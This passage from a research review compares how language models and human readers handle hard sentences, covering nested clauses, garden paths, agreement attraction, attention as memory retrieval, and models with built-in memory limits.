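| 4 | 87.0% | 53.0% | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83.9% | 51.0% | 99.5% | 93.1% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Without reasoning, Claude evidently relied more on plausibility as the nesting deepened. However, the implausible sentences both remove helpful clues and add misleading ones. Waiters usually do the seating, so the waiter in the sentence makes the wrong answer more plausible. The gap therefore reflects both the help that plausibility gives in one version and the harm it does in the other.

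Across all questions and all three models without reasoning, the gap was smaller, just over 9 percentage points with six levels of nesting. On some harder questions, such as those about the consequences of someone's involvement, the models did better with implausible sentences. Even with one level of nesting, Claude correctly answered fewer than half of the hardest questions about plausible sentences, so these questions evidently test more than syntax.

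Madhusudan and colleagues also tested 24 people and concluded that human accuracy varies unpredictably with depth. For plausible sentences, accuracy was 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% at levels one to four. But each figure comes from three people answering six questions about a single sentence, or 18 answers. The rise at level four could easily be due to that sentence or those three people.

### Seven kinds of difficult sentence

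*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) compared people with 31 models on seven sentence structures. Each person saw one sentence, word by word, and then had five seconds to answer a question about it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first four sentences are garden paths, and the correct answer to the question about each one is *no*.

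| Sentence and question | People | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3 14B | GPT-5, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. *Did the man hunt the deer?* | 13.3 | 40 | 12 | 32 |
| The complex houses married soldiers. *Are there complex houses?* | 18.5 | 43 | 22 | 45 |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. *Did the policeman see the lights?* | 29.7 | 38 | 10 | 45 |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. *Did the chef hire someone?* | 41.7 | 39 | 34 | 65 |
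| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. *Can you ignore head injuries?* | 28.0 | 65 | 79 | 83 |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. *Who did the student like?* | 32.3 | 44 | 79 | 98 |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. *Did the barber climb the mountain?* | 36.9 | 41 | 91 | 100 |

GPT-5 answered nearly every question about doubly nested sentences correctly but did badly on three of the four kinds of garden-path sentence. Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that nested sentences strain working memory, which models have more of than people, whereas garden-path sentences require a reader to discard a mistaken interpretation. They say this needs further testing.

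Random guessing on a yes–no question gives 50%, so a model with no understanding would score higher than people on the garden paths. Gemma scored higher than people on three of the four, but this is therefore not evidence of better comprehension. Scores well below 50%, like those of people and Qwen, suggest a consistent preference for the wrong answer.

That preference doesn't always come from the garden path. People also saw a clear version of the first sentence, *The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted*, and only 19.1% gave the answer the researchers counted as correct. The sentence doesn't specify what the man was hunting, but the deer is a reasonable guess. Most of the apparent misunderstanding in the first row may be this ordinary inference.

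The procedure may also have lowered the human scores. People could not reread the sentence, and late answers counted as wrong, whereas the models had the whole sentence available. This might help explain why people did so poorly on the sentence about the banker, which has only one relative clause.

Amouyal and colleagues found that human-like differences between the hard and easy versions of a sentence appeared mostly in models of intermediate ability, because weak models did badly on both versions and strong models did well on both. With doubly nested sentences, for instance, the largest Llama models no longer did worse on the hard version. If the human pattern disappears as models improve, it is more likely to reflect partial ability than a lasting limit acquired from human text.

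With more reasoning, GPT-5's average across the seven structures rose from 65.6% to 88.9%, and its score on the hunting sentences rose by 55 percentage points. Neither this comparison nor CenterBench includes a model released in 2026. GPT-5 already scored 98% on doubly nested sentences, so newer models probably also do well on them, but their accuracy on deeper nesting and garden paths would have to be tested separately.

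### Do models have a competence of their own?

Ziv and colleagues argue that the distinction between competence and performance does not apply to current language models. They see no reason to think that more time or working memory would change how a model handles nested clauses. Without that distinction, they say, researchers can't use models to explain why sentences become gradually harder for people as nesting deepens.

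The results with reasoning count against the first part of this argument. Claude's accuracy on the implausible six-level sentences rose from 43.0% to 91.9% when it could write out intermediate steps. Its trained parameters hadn't changed, so the lower score underestimated what it could do. Written steps provide more computation and a place to store partial results, so the improvement resembles what a person might achieve with pencil and paper.

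Extra reasoning does not help every model. In the comparison by Amouyal and colleagues, it lowered the smallest Qwen model's average score by about 26 percentage points. In CenterBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes replaced the grammatically correct verb with a more plausible one while reasoning. Extra reasoning helps only if a model can already make some use of the sentence's structure.

Millière gives other examples of models whose answers understate their abilities. GPT-3 did poorly when researchers asked it directly whether sentences were grammatical. Other researchers tested language models on minimal pairs instead, and the models did almost perfectly on most constructions. Centre embedding was an exception, but people were also near chance on it.

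Millière cautions that such gaps do not quite match Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, which separates knowledge of a grammar from the memory needed to use it. He also warns against a double standard in which researchers excuse human errors as lapses of performance but treat a model's errors as proof that it lacks competence.

Ziv and colleagues have a stronger case if they claim only that models lack the human version of the distinction. A transformer answering a question about a nested sentence still has access to every word, so it has not lost the first noun as a person might. It may instead have too few steps to work out the relationships, or its training may have included too few such sentences. Either problem could also make accuracy fall gradually with depth, so a gradual decline does not establish a memory limit.

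### Matching errors and matching causes

A similar error rate on one kind of sentence is weak evidence that a model reads as people do. Qwen3 14B's error rate averaged 19.5% on the four garden paths, close to the human 25.8%, but 83.0% on the other three structures, where people averaged 32.4%. Its results on the nested sentences, which depend more on memory, suggest that it does not read much as people do.

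Even if models and people scored the same on every structure, the causes could differ. A person who says that the man hunted the deer may have failed to revise their first interpretation, forgotten the earlier words, or made a sensible guess. A model could give the same answer because *hunted* and *deer* often occur together in its training text.

Changing the conditions and seeing whether people and models respond alike is more informative. If limited memory causes an error, letting people reread the sentence should reduce it, while a model that already has access to every word should need a different kind of help. If unfamiliarity causes the error, a few examples should help both. Lampinen's results suggest that examples help both with nested agreement, so unfamiliarity is a plausible shared cause there. However, the people in that experiment also received feedback.

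## Does attention work like human memory retrieval?

Some researchers compare the mechanisms of models and people directly, because similar errors can have different causes. A leading theory of how people connect a verb to its subject describes an operation much like attention, although engineers did not design attention to imitate human memory. If the two work alike, similar words might interfere with each other in transformers, even though transformers keep every word available.

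### Cue-based retrieval

According to cue-based retrieval theory, which Julie Van Dyke and Richard Lewis set out in 2003, people find an earlier word by its properties and do not search back through the sentence for it. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2025), in *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval*, illustrate the theory with a pair of sentences from Van Dyke's experiments:

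- *The worker was surprised that the resident who was living near the dangerous warehouse was complaining about the investigation.*
- *The worker was surprised that the resident who said that the warehouse was dangerous was complaining about the investigation.*

When readers reach *was complaining*, they need a noun that is a subject and is alive. They compare these two retrieval cues with all the stored nouns at once and retrieve the best match. *Resident* matches both cues. *Warehouse* matches neither in the version where the resident lives near it, but in *the warehouse was dangerous* it is a subject, so it matches one cue and competes with *resident*. People read *was complaining* more slowly in that version.

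Seven words separate *resident* from *was* in both versions, so distance in words cannot explain the slowdown. The slower version contains an extra clause, which may account for some of the slowdown.

### The attention formula

A transformer carries out attention in units called heads. For every word, each head computes three lists of numbers. The query represents what the current word needs, the key determines which queries a word matches, and the value holds the information that the head passes on. To process a word with query q, the head gives each available word j a score and turns the scores into weights:

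score(j) = q · k(j) / √d

weight(j) = e^score(j) / (sum of e^score over all available words)

output = Σ weight(j) × v(j)

The model computes q · k(j) by multiplying the query and key entry by entry and adding up the results, so the product is large when the two are similar. The query and key each have d entries, where d is 64 in the smallest GPT-2.

If only two words matter, and *resident* scores 2 and *warehouse* scores 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If *warehouse* matches better and scores 1, its weight rises to 0.27 and that of *resident* falls to 0.73. As in the human theory, matching depends on content, all the candidates compete at once, and a similar word reduces the right word's share.

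The analogy fails in other ways. In the usual version of the human theory, a reader retrieves one item, whereas an attention head returns a weighted mixture. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers), and they can gather different information about the same word. Unlike a person, a transformer keeps every word in its context window without decay.

The timing also differs. In the human theory, the verb provides the retrieval cues. A left-to-right language model computes a verb's surprisal before processing the verb, so the last query it uses comes from the preceding word, and the verb's own query can affect only later predictions. A model's surprisal at a verb and its attention from that verb are therefore evidence about different computations.

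### Swapping keys and values

Psychologists have found that people recall something best when the cues at recall overlap with those present when they learned it. This is the encoding specificity principle, which dates from 1973. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (Dinh, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study seven models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

Dinh and colleagues paired each factual prompt with another of equal length and similar structure but a different answer. While a model processed one prompt, they replaced its keys, its values or both with those from the other. When only the values were replaced, models gave the other prompt's answer between 50% and 90% of the time. When only the keys were replaced, models gave the right answer in about 30% to 40% of cases but did not switch to the other answer. The researchers compare this to a person who knows a word but cannot recall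 it.

Replacing both produced the other answer every time. That result is less informative because almost all the information attention could then pass on came from the other prompt.

In another experiment, the researchers used passages from books that the models had memorised. In selected attention heads, they set the keys of distinctive words to zero, such as *dormouse* and *caterpillar* in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. In most models, this damaged recall more than zeroing the keys of random words.

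These experiments support the idea that keys help locate information and values carry it. But they test recall of facts and books from training, not how models link words within a sentence. They also don't measure competition between similar words, which is the theory's explanation of what makes sentences hard for people.

### The key to the cabinets

Agreement attraction is the best-studied case of such competition. People sometimes say *The key to the cabinets are rusty*, making the verb agree with *cabinets* instead of *key*. They also notice the error less when reading. A wrong plural verb slows them down less after *cabinets* than after *cabinet*.

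Turk and Neu (2026), in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*, explain the error by listing the cues that *are* provides:

| Cue | *key* | *cabinets* | *cabinet* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | No | Yes | No |
| Has a form that a subject can take | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is in the subject position | Yes | No | No |

No noun matches all three cues, so readers usually notice the error, but they sometimes retrieve *cabinets* because it matches two. *Cabinet* matches only one and rarely causes errors. Counting matches alone would predict a tie between *key* and *cabinets*, so the theory works only if some cues matter more than others.

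In one version of the theory, readers predict the verb's number from the subject and search their memory only if the prediction fails. That would explain why *The key to the cabinets is rusty* causes little difficulty. A rival account, Marking and Morphing, attributes the error to the subject phrase, whose number becomes less clear when it contains a plural noun. Turk and Neu note that this account better explains why the phrase's meaning also affects errors.

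Von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, tested eleven transformers, ranging from about 120 million to 4 billion parameters, on sentences from a 2009 reading experiment. Every model assigned *were* a lower surprisal in *The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed* than in the same sentence with the singular *poster*, by an average of 2.4 bits.

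The study reports surprisal rather than error counts, but its averages allow a rough estimate of how often the models would make an error. After *poster*, *was* had about 7.2 bits less surprisal than *were*, which makes it about 150 times as probable. After *posters*, the difference was about 5 bits, so a typical model would write *were* about once for every 30 times it wrote *was*. The distractor makes the error much more likely, but the right verb is still far more probable. The nested sentences on which GPT-2 chose the wrong verb more than half the time were much harder.

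The models' results were less human-like for relative clauses such as *The marines who the officer want to promote*. The subject *officer* is right next to the verb, yet *marines* still makes the wrong verb easier for people. This is hard to explain by distance and is good evidence that people match cues. Eight of the eleven models showed this effect, but none reproduced the full human pattern, in which attraction appeared only with a singular subject and a wrong verb. The correct verb was also easier for all but one of the models in *The marine who the officers want to promote* than in the same clause with *marines*, although retrieval theory predicts that any effect of the distractor here would go the other way.

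Von der Malsburg and Padó raise the possibility that models show attraction only because people's agreement errors appear in the training text, which would be a form of distribution matching. This could explain why models do better with prepositional phrases, if writers make more errors there, but the researchers did not examine the training text.

### Measuring competition from attention

Ryu and Lewis (2021), in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, proposed a way to measure interference inside a model. They found attraction in GPT-2's surprisal, and they also calculated how widely its attention was spread:

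attention entropy = −Σ weight(j) log₂ weight(j)

The entropy is 0 if one word has all the weight and increases as the weight spreads out. In the earlier example, it rises from 0.53 to 0.84 when *warehouse* becomes a better match. Ryu and Lewis interpret high entropy as uncertainty about which word to retrieve. Researchers choose the cues by hand in theories of human retrieval, whereas GPT-2 learned its queries and keys from next-word prediction alone.

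The attention pattern resembled human interference, but the result depended on finding one head that specialised in linking verbs to their subjects. Ryu and Lewis later combined many heads, but once they accounted for surprisal, the measure was not very good at predicting how people read ordinary text.

Turk and Neu used surprisal and attention entropy to test whether nouns compete for the same reasons in models as in people. In German, the plural article *die* can introduce a subject or an object, while *den* cannot introduce a plural subject. People make more agreement errors after a distractor with *die* than after one with *den*. A German version of GPT-2 showed almost the same amount of attraction with both articles. The plural distractor reduced the wrong verb's surprisal by 0.60 with *die* and by 0.66 with *den*. Attention entropy, measured in a German version of the blank-filling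 model BERT, hardly changed in either case. The paper's abstract lists German as a success, but these results do not support that.

The English results were closer to human behaviour. In *The statue in the elves' gardens*, the plural *gardens* reduced the wrong verb's surprisal by 2.0 compared with *garden*, while the plural *elves'* reduced it by only 0.5 compared with *elf's*. People also make fewer errors with *elves'*, which cannot be a subject. But *gardens* is closer to the verb, so proximity could explain some of the difference. In Russian, singular nouns that look like plurals mislead people but not the models, which seem to infer the noun's number from the rest of the sentence.

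### From constructed sentences to whole stories

To apply attention entropy to ordinary text, Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, had to correct for sentence position, because attention can spread more widely when there are more earlier words. They removed the current word's attention to itself, rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1, and divided the entropy by its maximum:

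normalised entropy = −Σ p(j) log₂ p(j) / log₂ n

Here, p(j) is the rescaled weight on an earlier word and n is the number of earlier words. Because the model works with word pieces, the researchers made this calculation for each piece. They also measured how much the weights changed from one word to the next. In the best versions of both measures, they adjusted the weights for the size of the values, because GPT-2 often gives a large weight to a special marker that contributes almost nothing to the output.

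The table shows how much reading time increased with a one-standard-deviation increase in each measure and in surprisal, which was included in the same regression.

| Reading data | Attention measure | Effect of attention | Effect of surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories, self-paced | Normalised entropy | 6.87 ms | 2.56 ms |
| Natural Stories, self-paced | Change in attention | 6.59 ms | 2.82 ms |
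| Dundee, eye tracking | Normalised entropy | Not reliable | 4.22 ms |
| Dundee, eye tracking | Change in attention | 1.05 ms | 3.81 ms |

Attention therefore contains information about self-paced reading that surprisal does not capture, but it is less clear that this information concerns interference. Entropy had no reliable effect on eye movements, and it correlated at 0.90 or more with the change in attention, a different theoretical quantity. Oh and Schuler also summed the entropies of a word's pieces, so words that the model splits tend to get higher values. Such words are usually long or rare, and the regressions' controls for length and frequency may not have fully removed this effect.

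### Words or phrases?

Attention normally retrieves individual words or word pieces, but people might store whole phrases. Yoshida and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with a Transformer Grammar, which produces a sentence's structure along with its words. When the Transformer Grammar completes a phrase such as *the blue bird*, it combines the phrase into one list of numbers. If the next word is *sings*, attention at that word can retrieve the list but not the separate words in the phrase.

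Both networks had 252 million parameters and trained on the same 42 million word pieces from the *Wall Street Journal*. The researchers fitted a regression to 724,883 reading times from 180 readers of Natural Stories, then added each network's normalised entropy. The regression already included surprisal, word frequency and the number of items held in memory. The ordinary transformer's entropy improved the log-likelihood by 35.2, and the Transformer Grammar's improved it by 96.3. These are totals across all the reading times, so even the larger gain is only about 0.0001 per reading time.

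Each network also explained something the other did not. The Transformer Grammar did better at verbs, as expected if readers retrieve a whole phrase as the subject, while the ordinary transformer did better at words such as *his* and *her*. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that people have two kinds of memory for a sentence, one for its structure and one for its words.

The evidence that readers combine phrases into single items is weaker. The full network improved the fit by 96.1, while a version that included the structure but left out this step improved it by 86.3 in the same analysis. Results varied between training runs by more than this difference. The researchers also gave the networks the correct structure of every sentence, which a reader may not know until later.

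They then tested whether entropy was just another measure of distance. In a regression with both, a typical increase in entropy added 2.93 milliseconds, and a typical increase in distance, counted in content words, added 0.32 milliseconds. Both effects were reliable, so entropy does not simply duplicate distance. But its separate effect does not necessarily reflect interference, because attention may spread out simply to collect several kinds of useful information.

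### Changing the network to find causes

Attention weights show where information might come from, but researchers have to intervene in the network to find out whether that information matters. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) describes some heads that attend strongly from the verb to its subject and others that spread their attention over all the preceding words. The classification is tentative, but it suggests that high attention entropy need not be a sign of difficulty in a head that normally gathers information from many words.

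*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) locates a set of parameters that helps the smallest GPT-2 track whether a subject is singular or plural. Disabling that set in the attention part of layer 6 damaged agreement more than disabling the equivalent set anywhere else. The later layers also contained clearer information about number, as expected if layer 6 supplies it.

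*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that changing the subject from singular to plural had little effect on agreement through the attention weights. This is compatible with the layer 6 result if a head attends to the subject based on its position or grammatical role and then copies its number through the value. Number would then be part of what the head retrieves, not a cue for retrieving it. In the human theory, however, a plural verb causes attraction because number is a cue. A model could therefore make the same agreement error in a different way, by mixing in the plural value of *cabinets* without using number to choose which noun to attend to.

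These experiments test agreement in sentences with only one possible reading. A similar test for garden paths would have to identify separate internal features for the girl feeding the lamb and the girl being fed, then suppress one and measure whether *remained* became more or less surprising. Finding both features active would show that a model keeps both readings available, but only suppressing features would show whether its prediction depends on them.

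### Who did what to whom in the brain

Another approach is to compare the representations that models and people form after reading a sentence. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, scanned the brains of 30 people as they read 108 sentences. The sentences came in six sets with overlapping vocabulary. One set included *The cameraman brought the equipment to the director* and *The director brought the cameraman to the equipment*, which describe different events with the same words.

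The researchers used representational similarity analysis, which avoids having to match individual brain measurements to individual numbers in a model:

1. For every pair of sentences, calculate how similar the two patterns of brain activity are.
2. Calculate how similar the model's representations of the same two sentences are.
3. Correlate the two sets of similarities across all the pairs.

Across all 5,778 sentence pairs, the transformers did no better than a model that averaged the meanings of the words and ignored their order. In most of these pairs, the two sentences use different words, so they are easy to tell apart. The 918 pairs from the same set are a better test of structure. The table shows the correlations for those pairs with activity in the brain's language network and with similarity ratings from a separate group of about 500 people.

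| Model | Brain activity | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word meanings | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers, average of five | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph of the sentence's meaning | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate word meanings for each role | 0.070 | 0.683 |

The negative correlations arise because these models give sentences with swapped roles very similar representations, while the brain patterns for those sentences differ. The models that explicitly separate the doer from the receiver matched the brain better, but still weakly.

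Transformers may still be able to tell who did what. The role-based model in the last row used GPT-4, itself a transformer, to identify the roles. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of the sentences directly, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, better than any model in the table. The five transformers in the main comparison were mostly older or specialised systems that represent a sentence as a single list of numbers, so their results may not apply to how current chatbots process sentences.

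People's ratings of how similar the sentences were had almost no correlation with the brain patterns. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the two tasks encouraged different ways of reading, since only the raters compared sentences side by side. Even so, the brain patterns are hard to treat as a straightforward measure of what people understood. The analysis also used one three-second window per sentence, which is too coarse to show a reader retrieving a particular word.

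Denning, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, show that a model can contain information that barely affects which sentences it represents as similar overall. The four models they tested, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, represented *The lawyer saved the author* as more similar to *The author saved the lawyer* than to *The author was saved by the lawyer*, whereas people judged the opposite. Yet a simple classifier using only the weights of a single attention head in BERT could tell with 79% accuracy (chance is 50%) whether two sentences had the same roles, even for sentence structures it had not trained on. This was the best of 144 heads, so 79% may be a slight overestimate, but many other heads also did better than chance.

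Other studies report a closer match between models and brains. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, found that larger models matched brain activity during natural speech more closely, the reverse of the trend for reading times. In natural speech, different meanings usually come with different words, so a model can do well without representing roles as people do. Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, describes a similar dispute over a 2021 study in which transformers predicted nearly all the brain activity that any model could have predicted. A 2024 reanalysis attributed much of that success to how the researchers had divided their data and to the similarity of successive brain measurements.

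Similar representations show that two systems group sentences in similar ways, but not that they reached those groupings by the same steps or that either had difficulty processing the sentences. The sentences about the cameraman have only one clause each, so they put little strain on memory. The poor match is therefore not strong evidence against a shared memory limit, and a closer match would not have been evidence for one.

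### From a shared operation to a shared limit

Even if attention and human retrieval both work by matching cues, the amount of interference depends on how well the cues separate the right word from the others. If an attention head compares 100 words, and the right one scores 2 while the rest score 0, the right word gets only 7% of the weight because the small weights on the others add up. If training raises its score to 10, it gets 99.6%. Training can therefore make interference negligible whenever that improves prediction.

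People can also learn to use better cues, as the German and Dutch readers of nested sentences may have done. But theories of human retrieval usually include a limit that practice does not remove, such as decay or a cap on how many items a person can attend to at once. A standard transformer has neither limit, so Timkey and Linzen (2023) restricted their model to a single attention head in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*.

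Standard transformers still show some interference. Von der Malsburg and Padó found that larger models were more surprised by ungrammatical verbs after prepositional phrases, but size had no reliable effect on attraction. Interference may therefore persist with scale, at least up to 4 billion parameters. Filtered-corpus training, with agreement errors removed from the text, could help show why. If attraction disappeared, the models had probably copied it from people. If it remained, a more likely cause would be the way attention mixes information from similar words. Models and people would then share a source of error, but not a limit on how much they can remember.

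## What changes when a memory limit is built into a model?

If adding a memory limit makes a model's predictions more human-like, the model probably lacked that limit before. This inference can be wrong because a memory limit usually also changes how confident the model is and how well it predicts text, and either change could bring its surprisal closer to human reading times. Interpreting the result therefore requires knowing how the limit changes the model's computation, and whether researchers added it to a trained model or trained the model with it from the start.

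### Predicting from a faulty memory

Ordinary surprisal theory assumes that readers remember every earlier word. Futrell, Gibson and Levy (2020), in *Lossy-Context Surprisal*, drop that assumption, developing an idea from Futrell and Levy's *Noisy-context surprisal as a human sentence processing cost model*. A word's difficulty now depends on its surprisal given r, the reader's memory of the context, averaged over the memories that the context might leave:

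difficulty(word) ∝ average over r of [−log₂ p(word | r)]

p(word | r) = Σ p(c | r) × p(word | c)

The sum runs over every context c that could have produced the memory r. By Bayes' rule, p(c | r) is proportional to p(r | c) × p(c), so readers fill gaps in their memory with whatever is common in their language.

Suppose that someone reads *John threw the trash*, and that *out* comes next half the time, which gives it a surprisal of 1 bit. A reader who has forgotten the verb, but knows there was one, has to guess it. If the verb in such sentences is *threw* one time in eight, and for simplicity *out* never follows the other verbs, the probability of *out* falls to 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16, or 4 bits. If the reader forgets *threw* with probability e, the average surprisal is:

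(1 − e) × 1 + e × 4 = 1 + 3e

A 10% chance of forgetting gives 1.3 bits and a 50% chance gives 2.5. If forgetting becomes more likely with distance, *out* becomes harder to process the further it is from *threw*. Ordinary surprisal tends to predict the reverse, because a longer object narrows down how the sentence can continue.

The 3 in the formula is the strength of association between the two words, since remembering *threw* makes *out* eight (2³) times as likely. Forgetting a word makes the next one harder to predict only if the two are associated. This is how the theory leads to information locality.

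The theory also explains how one kind of memory could produce different errors in different languages. Futrell and colleagues wrote a toy grammar in which 20% of relative clauses end in a verb, as in English, and another in which all of them do, as in German. They deleted words from memory at the same rate in both. The theory predicted that a doubly nested sentence with a missing verb would be easier than the complete one in English but not in German, which matches how people read. When a structure is rare, a reader with a faulty memory tends to reconstruct a more common one that needs fewer verbs.

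This simulated reader has the distinction between competence and performance that Ziv and colleagues say language models lack. It has the whole grammar and makes errors only because of its memory. But the grammar covers only parts of speech, and the simulation does not explain why the middle verb is the easiest for people to do without.

### Choosing what to remember

Lossy-context surprisal leaves open which words people forget. Hahn, Futrell and colleagues (2022), in *A resource-rational model of human processing of recursive linguistic structure*, propose that people keep the words that help them most in predicting what comes next. They built a model on this principle:

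1. Each of the last 20 words has some probability of staying in memory, which depends on the word and on how far back it is.
2. A program adjusts these probabilities on Wikipedia text to make the average surprisal of the next word as low as possible, while limiting how many words the memory holds on average.
3. GPT-2 supplies the probabilities of the possible contexts and of the words that could follow them.

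The model learned to keep recent words and rare ones. It often forgets common words such as *that* because they are easy to reconstruct, but it sometimes reconstructs them wrongly. For example, *The report that the doctor annoyed the patient* still needs a verb, such as *was surprising*. A reader who misremembers it as *The report by the doctor annoyed the patient* has a complete sentence and expects no further verb.

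This mistake should be less common if the sentence starts with *The fact*, because *that* follows *fact* about 70% of the time but follows *report* only about 0.7% of the time. It should also be less common if the verb is *cured*, since reports do not cure patients. Hahn and colleagues tested these predictions with the maze task, with 100 people in one experiment and 200 in another. The table shows differences in response time at the final verb.

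| Comparison | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Two nested clauses instead of one | 217 ms slower | 337 ms slower |
| *report* instead of *fact*, with nested clauses | 166 ms slower | 105 ms slower |
| *annoyed* instead of *cured* | Not tested | 96 ms slower |
| *report* instead of *fact*, with no nested clause | 297 ms faster | 193 ms faster |

The memory-limited model predicted the direction of all four effects. Ordinary surprisal from GPT-2 predicted only the last, which occurs because readers of *The fact* expect *that* rather than a verb. The memory-limited model uses GPT-2's probabilities and changes only what the reader can remember, so this difference in predictions is good evidence that GPT-2 lacks the human limit. Hahn and colleagues conclude that human-like memory limits "need not emerge automatically" in neural networks.

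The kind of forgetting also matters. When every word was equally likely to stay in memory, the model predicted the effect of the noun but not the effect of extra nesting. A model that kept only the last few words did the reverse. The full model needed a moderate limit, because with 17 or more of the 20 words in memory it behaved like ordinary GPT-2, and with four or fewer it no longer distinguished the nested sentences.

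People also made the predicted mistake when writing. Hahn and colleagues asked speakers of English, Spanish and German to complete openings such as *The report that the doctor who the diplomat*. In all three languages, participants left out a verb more often after nouns like *report* than after nouns like *fact*. *Lossy Context Surprisal Predicts Task-Dependent Patterns in Relative Clause Processing* (McCurdy and Hahn, 2024) extends the approach to relative clauses.

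### Cutting the context short

A cruder method is to delete all but the last few words and have the model predict from those. *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2022) did this with English and Japanese models and compared the models' surprisal with gaze durations. The table shows the gain in fit per thousand reading times.

| Model | Parameters | All earlier words in the sentence | One earlier word |
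|---|---|---|---|
| English GPT-2 | 1.6 billion | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| English GPT-2 | 117 million | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| English transformer, trained on Wikipedia | 29 million | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Japanese transformer | 335 million | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| Japanese transformer | 29 million | 10.7 | 12.8 |

The shorter context helped larger models more, which nearly removed the disadvantage of the largest GPT-2. The result probably does not come from sentence fragments confusing the models, because the advantage of a short context grew slightly when the researchers trained the smaller models on text that included such fragments.

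This does not mean that readers remember only one word, since Michaelov and Levy's timing explanation for why simple word counts succeed would apply here too.

Among long dependencies in both languages, the benefit of a short context also depended on the type of grammatical link. Contrary to what we might expect, a longer context did not help at words that complete a long dependency in English, and in Japanese it helped when the linked words were two or three words apart but not when they were further apart.

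Kuribayashi and colleagues also point out that a shorter context makes a model's predictions less confident, which might explain the improvement. Oh and Linzen cite an experiment that supports this concern. Making a model's probabilities more even, without shortening its context, also improved the fit to human data. The benefit of truncation is therefore stronger evidence that the models' ordinary predictions are too confident than that memory explains the better fit.

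### Favouring recent words

A gentler method keeps every word available but biases attention towards recent ones. In 2024, Andrea de Varda and Marco Marelli added such a bias to GPT-2 after training and reported a better fit to reading times. Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, compared it with ALiBi, a method that engineers had designed to help transformers handle texts longer than those they had trained on. Both change the attention score of each earlier word before the model converts scores into weights:

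de Varda and Marelli: new score = α × e^(−λ × distance) + (1 − α) × score

ALiBi: new score = score − m × distance

De Varda and Marelli chose the values that best fit one set of reading times, α = 0.37 and λ = 82.86. With these values, the bonus is 0.37 for the current word piece and effectively zero (about 10⁻³⁶) for the one before it. The formula also shrinks every original score by 37%, which spreads attention more evenly over the earlier words. This is hardly gradual memory loss, so even a reliable improvement would provide little evidence about decay.

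ALiBi produces gradual decay because subtracting m × distance from a word's attention score multiplies the word's weight by e^(−m × distance), before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. Clark and colleagues gave the four attention heads in each layer different values of m, from 1/4 to 1/256. For a word 16 pieces back, the head with the largest m multiplies the weight by 0.02 and the one with the smallest multiplies it by 0.94.

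The models were small two-layer transformers, trained on about two billion word pieces and tested on six English collections. The table shows the total gain in fit, which was 2,149 for a model with no bias.

| Bias | Added after training | Present during training too |
|---|---|---|
| De Varda and Marelli's | 2,131 | 2,115 |
| ALiBi, same decay in every head (m = 1) | 1,951 | 2,288 |
| ALiBi, different decay in each head | 2,088 | 2,553 |

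De Varda and Marelli's bias did not improve the overall fit to reading times. Clark and colleagues found that ALiBi worsened the fit when added to an already trained model, but improved it by 19% when the model was trained with ALiBi. About 60% of that improvement came from one dataset, recorded from readers of the Agatha Christie novel, and the fit to gaze durations in the Dundee editorials did not improve.

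The model with ALiBi also predicted text better than the model without it. In small models like these, better prediction usually brings a better fit to reading times, so ALiBi may have improved the fit by helping the model learn, regardless of any human-like forgetting. Heads with different decay rates did seem to specialise. Those with steep decay attended more to a verb's subject or object, while links between a pronoun and an earlier noun relied more on a head with slower decay.

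### One retrieval at a time

Human memory may be limited in how much it can retrieve at once, as well as in how long it retains things. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* describes a recurrent network that has a single attention head and so makes one retrieval per word. The recurrent part is deliberately simple so that the network has to use attention to recover distant words.

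The researchers tested the memory-limited network on sentences in which the wrong noun fits the verb's meaning. People are more likely to accept *cuts* after *The drawer with the knife* than after *The drawer with the handle*, although drawers cannot cut anything. In the network, *knife* drew attention away from *drawer*, and a plural noun before a plural verb had a similar effect. In GPT-2, one specialised attention head showed interference only from number and another only from meaning, so a single head gives a simpler account of both.

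The single-head network did not give a better fit, though. GPT-2's surprisal already showed the human pattern, so the experiment is not evidence that the pattern comes from a limit GPT-2 lacked. The single head was also far less selective than people. Without a competing noun, people correctly rejected the verb 75% to 90% of the time, but the subject received only 53% to 56% of the attention that the network divided between the two nouns. The network was limited to one retrieval, but that retrieval could still mix many words.

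### Fleeting memory

A memory limit could also affect how a model learns. In 1993, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman reported that a recurrent network learned a toy language better if its memory was short at first, and many researchers have since suggested that children benefit from poor memories in a similar way. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, tested transformers with a fixed memory limit.

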